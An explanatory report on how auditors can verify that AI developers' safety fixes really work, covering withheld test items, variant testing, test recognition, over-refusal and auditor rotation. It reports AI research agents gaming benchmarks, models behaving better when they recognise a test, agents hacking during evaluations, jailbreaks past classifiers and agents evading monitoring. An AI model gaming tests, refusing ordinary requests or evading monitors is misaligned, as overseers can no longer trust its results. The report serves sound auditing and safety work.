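An auditor can check whether a developer has trained on the test by withholding some of the items. The first auditor of the chatbot could have given the developer 25 of the 50 prompts, so that its engineers could reproduce the problem, and withheld the other 25. If the repaired chatbot then passes on all the shared prompts but fails on eight of the withheld ones, the training has mostly taught it to refuse the shared prompts.

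Secret test items don't stay secret for long. If the auditor runs them on the developer's servers, copies remain in the developer's logs and may end up in training data. The auditor can ask the developer to exclude those logs from training, but should also write new items for each re-audit. Secret items also become a less reliable test if the developer uses them to choose a fix. If it prepares ten versions and releases the one that scores best on the secret items, part of that score will be luck.

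Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took precautions against both problems. They had AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, work as researchers and train small open models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test items) without seeing the items. Another benchmark stayed entirely hidden from them.

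The researchers had used this hidden benchmark to choose among the leading fixes, so they needed a different test for the final check. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios and talks with the model under test, and another AI model scores the result.

Some of the agents tried to cheat. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempted fixes. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and in ten it wrote training data that imitated the format of a benchmark. None of the flagged attempts became a fix that the researchers reported. Engineers with a deadline could do the same things without thinking of them as cheating, so an auditor should ask how many times the developer ran a test before reporting a pass and what data it used for the repair.

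### Testing variants of the fault

The best counts of how often an old fault returns in a new form come from software security. Maddie Stone, then at Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, studied zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Of the 24 zero-days that researchers detected in 2020, six were closely related to previously disclosed flaws. In the first half of 2022, at least nine of 18 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched (Stone, 2022). *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) reports that 17 of the 41 detected in all of 2022 were variants of previously reported flaws.

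The counts cover only flaws that attackers exploited and somebody noticed, which leaves out the great majority of patches, so these shares don't mean that 41 per cent of patches fail. Some variants also arose without a failed patch. In one case, Apple and Microsoft had each maintained their own copy of the same old code for more than 20 years, and attackers exploited a flaw in Apple's copy that resembled one reported to Microsoft. The mix of targets has also changed since then. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that web browsers, which featured heavily in the earlier counts, accounted for less than 10 per cent of the zero-days exploited in 2025. Still, the counts are good evidence that attackers look for new flaws close to old ones.

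The individual cases show what repeating the original test would miss. Vendors often blocked the route used in the demonstration but left the underlying flaw, so attackers reached it by another route. Apple fixed one flaw by checking that a number was not too large, but did not check whether it was too small. Another flaw, in the software behind Apple's browser, was fixed in 2013, but a change in 2016 undid the patch, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022. One attacker used the same method on four similar flaws in Internet Explorer within about two years.

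Stone calls a patch correct if it stops all exploitation of the flaw, and comprehensive if the vendor has applied it everywhere the flaw occurs. An auditor can check a software patch partly by reading the code to see whether it removes the cause. This is much harder with a trained model, because training changes a great many numerical settings and no single line of code contains the fault. The auditor has to rely more on testing variants.

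Chen and colleagues found that a fix can work on one benchmark and fail on others that test for the same weakness. They ran one team of agents against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it is reading. The best fix closed 71 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the figures were 2 per cent and minus 12 per cent, where the negative figure means that the repaired model did worse than the original.

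The researchers repeated the experiment with disguised harmful requests. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark and raised their scores on it. When the researchers tried each team's winning fix on three benchmarks that the team had not used, the average change in score was close to zero. A re-auditor who had only the original benchmark would have closed the finding in all three cases.

The fixes held up much better when the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), so a fix that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. For example, closing 80, 50 and 0 per cent of the distance on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 43 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. An auditor could combine results from several kinds of variant in the same way, so that success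 on one kind does not hide failure on another.

For all ten behaviours, the top fix beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. In the Petri conversations, which lasted one, three or five turns, the chosen fixes reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

However, a higher benchmark score did not always mean a safer model. For deception, the researchers ran Petri on fixes from different parts of the ranking and scored them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A fix near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the top-ranked fix 5.7. They tested only two behaviours, with four fixes for each, so they treat the question as open. Still, the result gives an auditor reason not to be too impressed when a developer raises a benchmark score from good to excellent.

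Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training, which a commercial model would probably receive, and they chose behaviours that public benchmarks already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that where research is hard to check, automated work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. If developers start to automate fixes, auditors may receive many more closed findings, and those without a good benchmark will need the most attention.

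The auditor can design variants for the chatbot by first listing the features of the original 50 prompts. They were in English, took one message each, framed the request as fiction and concerned one kind of experiment. The auditor then changes one feature at a time, for example by spreading the request over several messages or replacing the fiction with a claim of professional need. If the chatbot fails only when the conversation is long, the developer can focus on how it handles long conversations. The auditor should also change several features together, since a model may withstand each change alone but fail when they are combined.

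### Tests that the model may recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than it does with customers. In a statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam said he believes evaluators are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models think nobody is watching. This is one insider's judgement, not a measurement. Retraining could plausibly make the problem worse, because a model trained on scenarios that look like tests may learn to behave well mainly in those scenarios.

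Testers may have a record of what a model did and still be unable to tell how it understood the situation. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on agents that had hacked during its tests. The institute had given them internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking. It was not yet sure when an agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed the scenario was fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

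An auditor who can read the model's written reasoning can at least count how often it mentions being tested, before and after the fix. Suppose the auditor runs 200 scenarios on each version. The old model misbehaves in 40 and mentions a test in 20. The repaired model misbehaves in four (2 per cent) but mentions a test in 120. If all four failures are among the 80 scenarios where it doesn't mention a test, its failure rate in those is 5 per cent, which is probably a better guide to ordinary use. Even that rate may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

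Chen and colleagues required this kind of check in some of their later experiments, including one in which Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the AI researcher, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any fix that made the model more likely to recognise an evaluation, however much it improved the model's behaviour. The winning fix brought the early version to 65 per cent on their measure of good behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the AI researcher was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri no longer provided independent evidence that the fix worked elsewhere.

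The best remedy is a test that closely resembles real use. Brundage and colleagues call this resemblance ecological validity and want auditors to protect it. For the chatbot, the auditor could start from real conversations, with personal details removed, and insert the dangerous request where a user might plausibly make it. The auditor should keep the spelling mistakes, changes of subject and unfinished tasks. An auditor inside the company can also compare how often the chatbot gave harmful help in actual use in the month before the fix and the month after.

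Realistic tests take more work to build than lists of prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest, as future research, a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test that models find hard to recognise as one. Realistic tests can also be dangerous when the model is an agent that can act on outside systems, so the auditor should give it convincing copies of those systems and make sure it can't reach the real ones.

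### Confirming which version was tested

A developer may run several versions of a model at once, with different instructions and filters for different customers. If it gives the auditor a version with stricter settings, even by accident, the auditor will see a problem as fixed when customers still face it.

The auditor can ask the developer to compute a cryptographic fingerprint of both the tested model and the one on the live servers. This is a short code that changes if anything in the model file changes, so the auditor can use it to check that the two models match. The fingerprint doesn't cover the filters or the instructions, so the auditor has to compare those separately. It also helps to send some of the test prompts through an ordinary customer account. Buolamwini and Raji tested all five companies' services as a customer would, so their results applied to the products the companies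 were selling. If the chatbot fails on 1 per cent of prompts through the auditor's special access and 9 per cent through a customer account, the auditor should find out why before closing any findings.

Special access helps an auditor learn which part of a fix is working. OpenAI says it gave the UK institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the ability to have particular protections switched off during testing. With similar access to the chatbot, the auditor might find that it gives harmful help on 10 of 100 new prompts with the filter off and on none with the filter on. That would mean the retraining left a weakness that the filter covers, and that any product using the model without the filter is exposed.

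Results from a prototype or a partly disabled system don't carry over to the finished product. After testing the parts, the auditor still needs to test the complete system with its normal settings.

### Safeguards that outsiders have attacked repeatedly

Government testers have already worked with developers in repeated rounds of attacks and fixes. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix vulnerabilities, in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also took part.

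The clearest example is Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to screen conversations with its Claude models. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the British and American testers attacked several successive versions and found a number of ways past them, including disguised text and a universal jailbreak (a method that works for many different harmful requests). In response, Anthropic changed the system's design and improved particular filters. CyberScoop reports that the testers had access at different stages of development, so they could attack a repaired version before customers relied on it.

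This is much closer to a real re-examination than a developer's announcement of a patch. But to judge whether the last version resists the attacks that defeated the first, an auditor would need to see how each version did against the same attacks and against new ones.

CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could remotely control the user's session and impersonate the user. The demonstrated attack worked about half the time. OpenAI quickly deployed fixes, but vendors who patch a demonstrated attack often remain vulnerable to similar ones, so these flaws are good candidates for a re-auditor to test with variants of the original attack.

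The UK AI Security Institute found ways past the safeguards of every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. However, for certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. That comparison covers only two models, and the institute notes that safeguards vary a lot.

It is useful to agree in advance how much effort a repaired safeguard should withstand before the auditor closes the finding. If the auditor waited until nobody could defeat the safeguard, the finding would never close. Suppose the first testers broke a chatbot's protections in two hours. The auditor could give equally skilled testers 40 hours with the repaired version and report how far they got. If they fail, the auditor can say that the safeguard withstood 40 hours of expert attack with the tools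 available that month. Better tools would be a reason to repeat the test.

### Damage from the fix

A fix can remove the reported fault and cause another. Stone recounts that Google's Chrome developers corrected an incomplete patch with a more cautious one, which introduced another security flaw. IBM tried to reduce its errors on darker-skinned faces by building a more varied collection of photographs, but it took them from Flickr without the consent of the people pictured.

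The most obvious damage a fix can do to an AI model is to make it refuse too much. A chatbot that refuses every request will pass any test of whether it refuses harmful ones. In experiments with disguised harmful requests, the fixes that Chen and colleagues rejected for this reason scored far better than those they accepted, closing 80 per cent of the distance to a perfect score on one benchmark, compared with 29 per cent. In the worst case, the model answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58 per cent.

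The auditor should therefore pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that resembles it. For the chatbot, the harmless prompts might include requests for fiction about scientists and ordinary questions about laboratory safety. If the repaired model refuses these much more often than the old one did, customers may press the developer to loosen the fix, and the original problem could return.

Small tests can easily miss less obvious damage. Chen and colleagues tested every fix on general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow detailed instructions, and rejected those that caused a statistically clear decline. In the ten fixes they reported, knowledge and mathematics mostly held up, but instruction-following got worse in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five. All ten still passed, because with 200 prompts the check could not reliably detect a fall of less than about 11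 to 13 points.

If the fixes had no real effect on instruction-following, and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 times. Several of the fixes started from the same model, so the ten results are not fully independent, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss as chance. An auditor who reads "no significant decline" in a developer's report should ask how large a decline the test could have detected. Detecting a decline half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts, or 800 instead of 200.

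The auditor should also rerun tests for other findings on the same model, because training that reduces one kind of bad behaviour can increase another. All these comparisons require the old version, so the developer should keep it available until the re-audit is over.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the auditor runs new variants on the repaired chatbot and sees no failures. How many trials must the auditor run to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent?

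The formula for drawing fixes from a very long list works here too, with trials in place of fixes. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, it gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

To support the claim that a chatbot fails less than 1 per cent of the time, the auditor needs 299 trials without a failure. A chatbot that failed 1 per cent of the time or more would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed, which is 300 for a limit of 1 per cent, 60 for 5 per cent and 3,000 for 0.1 per cent. If one trial fails, the auditor needs 473 in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim about 1 per cent.

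As with sampled fixes, a weaker check requires a larger sample. If an AI judge marks the answers and catches only 80 per cent of the harmful ones, the auditor needs 373 clean trials instead of 299. The auditor must also fix the number of trials in advance and report every run. Otherwise, a developer whose model fails 1 per cent of the time could run the 299 trials five times and have a 22 per cent chance of getting at least one clean set to show the auditor.

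The trials must also be independent. An auditor may learn little more from 300 prompts made by rewording ten scenarios 30 times each than from ten prompts, because a model that handles one wording will often handle the others. Ten trials without a failure only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent. Chen and colleagues allowed for this when they chose their benchmarks, by counting the underlying scenarios rather than the prompts generated from them.

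The result applies only to the kinds of trial the auditor sampled. Suppose all 300 trials were single messages, and the chatbot never fails on those but fails in 20 per cent of long conversations. If long conversations make up a tenth of real use, the overall failure rate is 2 per cent, twice the 1 per cent limit the auditor claimed to have ruled out. To make the claim separately for four kinds of conversation, the auditor would need 299 clean trials of each, or 1,196 in all.

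Attackers widen the gap between tests and real use further, because they choose the kind of prompt that works and can keep trying. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. For a severe finding like the chatbot's, 300 trials without a failure are therefore useful evidence about ordinary users, but the auditor also needs skilled testers who change their approach after each refusal.

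## Reporting the result and choosing who re-examines

After the checks, the auditor has to report what became of every finding on the inherited list, including those nobody checked. The report should separate at least six outcomes, because "fixed" and "not fixed" alone would hide too much.

| Outcome | When to use it | What the auditor should add |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Independent evidence shows that the developer made the fix and that it works | The date, the version of the system and how thoroughly the auditor tested it |
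| Partly fixed | The fix works in some places or against some attacks, but not others | What remains open |
| Not fixed | The developer never made the fix, or it never worked | The developer's explanation, including any decision to accept the risk |
| Recurred | The fix once worked, but the problem has come back | When somebody last confirmed the fix, and what has changed since |
| No longer applicable | The system or practice has gone, and no successor could have the same problem | What the auditor checked before deciding this |
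| Not re-examined | The auditor did not check the fix, or could not finish the check | The reason, such as lack of time, a narrow scope or refused access |

A problem that came back looks the same in a test as one that never went away, but the two cast doubt on different fixes. If the patch never worked, the developer probably closes findings too easily, and the auditor should doubt others that it closed in the same way. If the patch worked until an upgrade, the auditor should look at older fixes that the same upgrade could have broken. If nobody tested the patch when it was new, the auditor can't tell which happened and should record the finding as not fixed, with its history unknown.

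*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* includes two further states that a re-auditor could adapt. If the people responsible for a piece of research don't meet the auditors in time, the result is "Unable to Assess", and the developer faces the same restrictions as after a failure until the meeting takes place, so a team gains nothing by stalling. If the developer appeals a result, the restrictions normally stay in force until a review board decides. A re-auditor could keep a finding open while the developer refuses access, and publish a disputed result together with the developer's objection.

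### How a partial list misleads

Suppose an auditor re-examines 10 of 30 earlier findings about a developer and reports that nine of the fixes work. Most readers would conclude that the developer fixes about 90 per cent of its problems.

The full list has nine verified fixes, one that failed, two findings that no longer apply and 18 that nobody re-examined. Of the 28 findings that still matter, between nine and 27 (32 to 96 per cent) may have a working fix. If the auditor had chosen the 10 it re-examined at random, a reader could narrow that range. But suppose the contract kept the other 18 out of scope, and four of those were severe. Every sentence in the short report would be true, but it would still mislead readers. A year later, a report on 10 easier findings might show that all 10 fixes work, and readers could mistake that for progress.

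### An opinion on one weakness

The PCAOB addresses this problem in AS 6115, its standard for retesting a single weakness in a company's financial controls. An auditor who reports on only some of a company's known weaknesses must state that the earlier audit identified others and that the auditor gives no opinion on whether those still exist. The auditor must also attach the earlier report or tell readers where to find it. An AI auditor could copy this requirement almost word for word.

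The engagement is voluntary, and the company chooses the date to which the opinion applies. The auditor can conclude only that the weakness still exists or that it no longer does. The PCAOB doesn't permit a qualified opinion, so if anything restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must either withdraw from the engagement or decline to give an opinion.

This strictness would stop an AI developer from obtaining a favourable opinion on a fix that it had only partly let the auditor inspect. Its drawback is that managers may claim a weakness is gone once it is no longer severe enough to count as material. A developer that cut the unmonitored share of its agents' traffic from 25 to 2 per cent might then obtain an opinion that the weakness no longer exists, even though some of the traffic was still unmonitored. An AI report therefore also needs the "partly fixed" outcome.

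A company can also keep a bad result out of the published report. If the auditor finds that one weakness has gone and another persists, the company may narrow its claim to cover only the one that has gone. The auditor must tell the company's audit committee in writing about the weakness that persists. Readers of the report learn that the company once reported this weakness, but not that the auditor has just tested it and found it still there. A rule for AI audits could prevent this by requiring auditors to report the result of every check they start.

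AS 6115 has been in effect since February 2006. PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* lists it among the standards for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and no headline in PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* from 9 September to 19 November 2026 is about a change to it. Accounting Today reported that when PCAOB proposed the idea, board member Daniel Goelzer called it a "narrowly drawn tool" and hoped auditors would use it sparingly.

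Such an opinion would appeal to AI developers because they could get it without waiting for a full audit. OpenAI, for instance, could ask METR for an opinion that, as of 1 March, agents could no longer switch off OpenAI's monitoring. But developers would mostly commission these opinions for fixes they already trusted, so several favourable ones would reveal little about the other fixes. Each opinion would also apply to a single date. The PCAOB's template report warns that controls may become inadequate as conditions change, and the auditor has to ask about any changes between the chosen date and the date of the report. An AI developer could easily introduce a new model between those dates.

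### Twelve months to fix a problem in private

The PCAOB also inspects audit firms, and the law gives those firms a strong reason to fix the problems it finds. The PCAOB explains that, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, it publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report.

The PCAOB applied the rule in March 2026, when it published the withheld criticisms from one earlier report because the firm had not dealt with them in time (PCAOB, 2026). It did the same for two more reports on 1 September (PCAOB, 2026).

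Publication can take far longer than 12 months, however. PCAOB staff set out the timetable in slides for discussion in summer 2026, which the board has not adopted as policy. In their example, inspectors examine a firm's work between April and August 2025 and issue the report on 31 March 2026, and the firm has until 31 March 2027 to respond. Staff want the board to decide within four to nine months of that deadline, but past decisions have taken from four months to three years. In the slowest case, the public would learn in 2030 about a weakness that inspectors found in 2025. An AI developer with three major releases a year would release 12 more models between the report and its publication.

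A similar rule for AI would suit findings that are dangerous to publish before they are fixed. A developer in Illinois can redact a security weakness from its published audit report and has no deadline for revealing it. Under a deadline rule, the redaction would expire unless someone independent had verified the fix.

The rule would need some changes. An outsider can't do much with the news that an accounting firm trains its staff badly, but an attacker could use a description of an open gap in a monitoring system. When a developer misses the deadline, the auditor or regulator could publish that the weakness exists, how severe it is and what date was missed, but keep the method of exploiting it secret until the fix works. Twelve months is also too long for a flaw that a model could exploit immediately. Three months might suit a faulty safeguard, and the full year a change in how managers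 make decisions, though these periods are a matter of judgement. Somebody would also have to decide whether a fix is good enough, and no official in Illinois has that job.

Privacy also makes the regulator hard to judge. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calls the recent improvement in the largest firms' inspection results astonishing and asks whether the firms got better or the regulator softened under political pressure. It says any answer is speculative because the PCAOB's internal processes are not public. Outsiders would have the same doubt about an AI regulator that approved fixes in private. If the regulator published the number of findings at each severity, with their outcomes, outsiders could at least see how often it was satisfied.

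### Making repeat findings count

A repeat finding shows that a developer's earlier response failed, so it deserves more weight than a new finding of the same kind. The PCAOB staff's slides list recurrence and duration among the factors for rating how severe a quality-control problem is. The firm's inspection history and the effectiveness of its earlier fixes would also help determine how much inspectors examine next time. In the slides' example for large firms, inspectors would examine 10 to 25 audits at a lower-risk firm and 25 to 60 at a higher-risk one, before any targeted additions. They could rely partly on the lower-risk firm's own tests, but not on the higher-risk firm's.

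Besides putting the repeat finding in the mandatory core, an AI auditor could likewise raise its severity by one grade, check other fixes by the same team and stop accepting the developer's own tests in that area.

The consequences for the developer should grow too. For repeated failures, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes suspending the responsible unit's right to release anything, withdrawing the affected releases and adding safeguards. If failures are widespread, the developer would also have to change its safety framework. A milder version for earlier findings might require a named executive to take responsibility after one repeat. After a second, it might bar new systems from relying on the safeguard until an auditor has verified it.

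Heavier consequences for repeat problems give the developer more reason to argue that a problem is new. The auditor can settle most of these disputes by counting a problem as a repeat if the original fix, working as promised, would have prevented it. Heavy penalties could also tempt staff to hide a recurrence they discover themselves, so the developer should face a lighter penalty if it reports the problem before the auditor finds it.

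Verified findings should also remain open to later checks. If a developer makes three releases a year and each has a 10 per cent chance of breaking a fix, a working fix has only a 39 per cent chance of surviving three years, so age alone never makes it safe. A severe finding should therefore stay eligible for random checks for as long as the system, or a successor that could have the same problem, remains in use, even if the auditor has left the finding out of the mandatory core because somebody verified it recently.

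Keeping every minor finding on the list forever would make the draw a weaker deterrent. If the list grows from 40 findings to 80 and the auditor still draws 10, each finding's chance of selection halves to 12.5 per cent, which may be too low to deter the developer from skipping an expensive fix. A minor finding could leave the draw after two clean checks at least a year apart, if the second followed a major change to the system. If the problem then returned, the auditor would still call it a repeat.

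### The original auditor or a new one

The auditor who found a problem has advantages in checking the fix because they know which steps made an attack work, which staff gave useful answers and which explanations turned out to be wrong. A new auditor may need weeks to learn this, and may never learn what the developer told the previous auditor in private.

But the original auditor may also have a judgement to defend. If METR accepted a fix in 2026 and later found that it had never worked, METR would have to report its own mistake, whereas another organisation could report the failure without harming its reputation. If the developer instead closed the finding without any independent check, METR would have no earlier approval to protect, and its knowledge of the flaw would make it a good choice. It might even be too strict, since a persistent flaw would show that it had been right to report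 it.

Familiarity can also make auditors lenient. Raji and colleagues cite two studies of how auditors' relationships affect their work. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that monitors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. The other study found that credit-rating teams made less accurate evaluations when they dealt directly with clients. AI evaluators who work inside a developer for months will probably get to know its staff better than a factory monitor knows a supplier's. The risk may therefore be greater for them, but nobody has measured it.

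Changing auditors is a less certain remedy than these results suggest. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires an audit firm to rotate the partner who leads a client's audit, but Raji and colleagues describe the evidence on mandatory rotation as mixed. One study found few benefits from changing partners, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners find some errors their predecessors missed. Other studies found that auditors gain expertise the longer they work with a client. Of the 13 audit systems that Raji and colleagues compared, only US financial audits and California's checks on greenhouse gas reports require rotation.

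How auditors are chosen and paid may matter more than whether they are new. A two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, which Duflo and others published in 2013, tested a different arrangement for environmental auditors. According to Raji and colleagues, audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool distributed by the government instead of by the firm they audited. Because researchers assigned the arrangement at random, the trial is better evidence of cause than a comparison of existing audits. But the arrangement also included assigning auditors to firms at random and rechecking some of their work, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the change in payment alone.

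Without such protections, changing auditors can do harm. Scholl recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, if a credit-rating agency's employee refused a bank the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant agency. An AI developer unhappy with a finding could likewise replace the auditor who raised it and present the change as rotation. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A developer could also be required to publish its reason for changing auditors while severe findings are open.

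For a severe finding, it is probably best to have a new auditor decide the outcome with help from the original one. Under the PCAOB's rules for AS 6115, an auditor who has not yet completed a controls audit at the company must ask the previous auditor why they concluded the weakness existed and what they know about the company's ability to correct it. An AI auditor should also ask for the exact steps of any attack. If the original auditor helped design the fix, they should hand over their notes and take no part in the decision, because they would otherwise be checking their own work.

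### Rotation with few evaluators

This assumes that a developer has several competent auditors to choose from. Suppose only four organisations can test whether AI agents can escape a developer's monitoring, and a rule bars each from auditing the same developer again for three years. Annual audits from 2028 to 2031 would use all four. If one closed before its turn, or a developer bought it, nobody would be eligible in 2031. The same four would also have to serve every other developer.

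The field is already closely connected. Three of the four organisations that OpenAI engaged in November 2026 (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) had staff who contributed to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also warns that evaluators may be unwilling to report failures because they depend on the voluntary participation of a few leading developers. Rotating among developers does not remove this pressure, since an evaluator with three possible clients can hardly afford to lose one.

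Some safeguards would make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. This would reduce conflicts of interest but also temporarily keep some of the few people with the right experience out of the work.

Rotating people would be less demanding than rotating organisations. METR could send a different lead researcher to OpenAI every two years and keep one member of the old team for continuity. The new lead would have less of a personal stake in the earlier conclusions, although METR would still depend on OpenAI for access. Brundage and colleagues also suggest subcontracting and consortia when one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. A consortium could assign each severe finding to a member that had not closed it before.

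Independent back-checks would need even fewer people. After METR had verified 10 fixes, a regulator could pick two at random and ask another organisation to repeat the tests from METR's notes. If each repeat took two days, the second organisation would need four days, compared with weeks for a full audit. METR would know that any of its tests might be repeated, much as the developer knows that any of its fixes might be checked. In such a small field, two evaluators who regularly check each other could agree to be lenient with each other, so the regulator should choose the fixes and receive the results directly.
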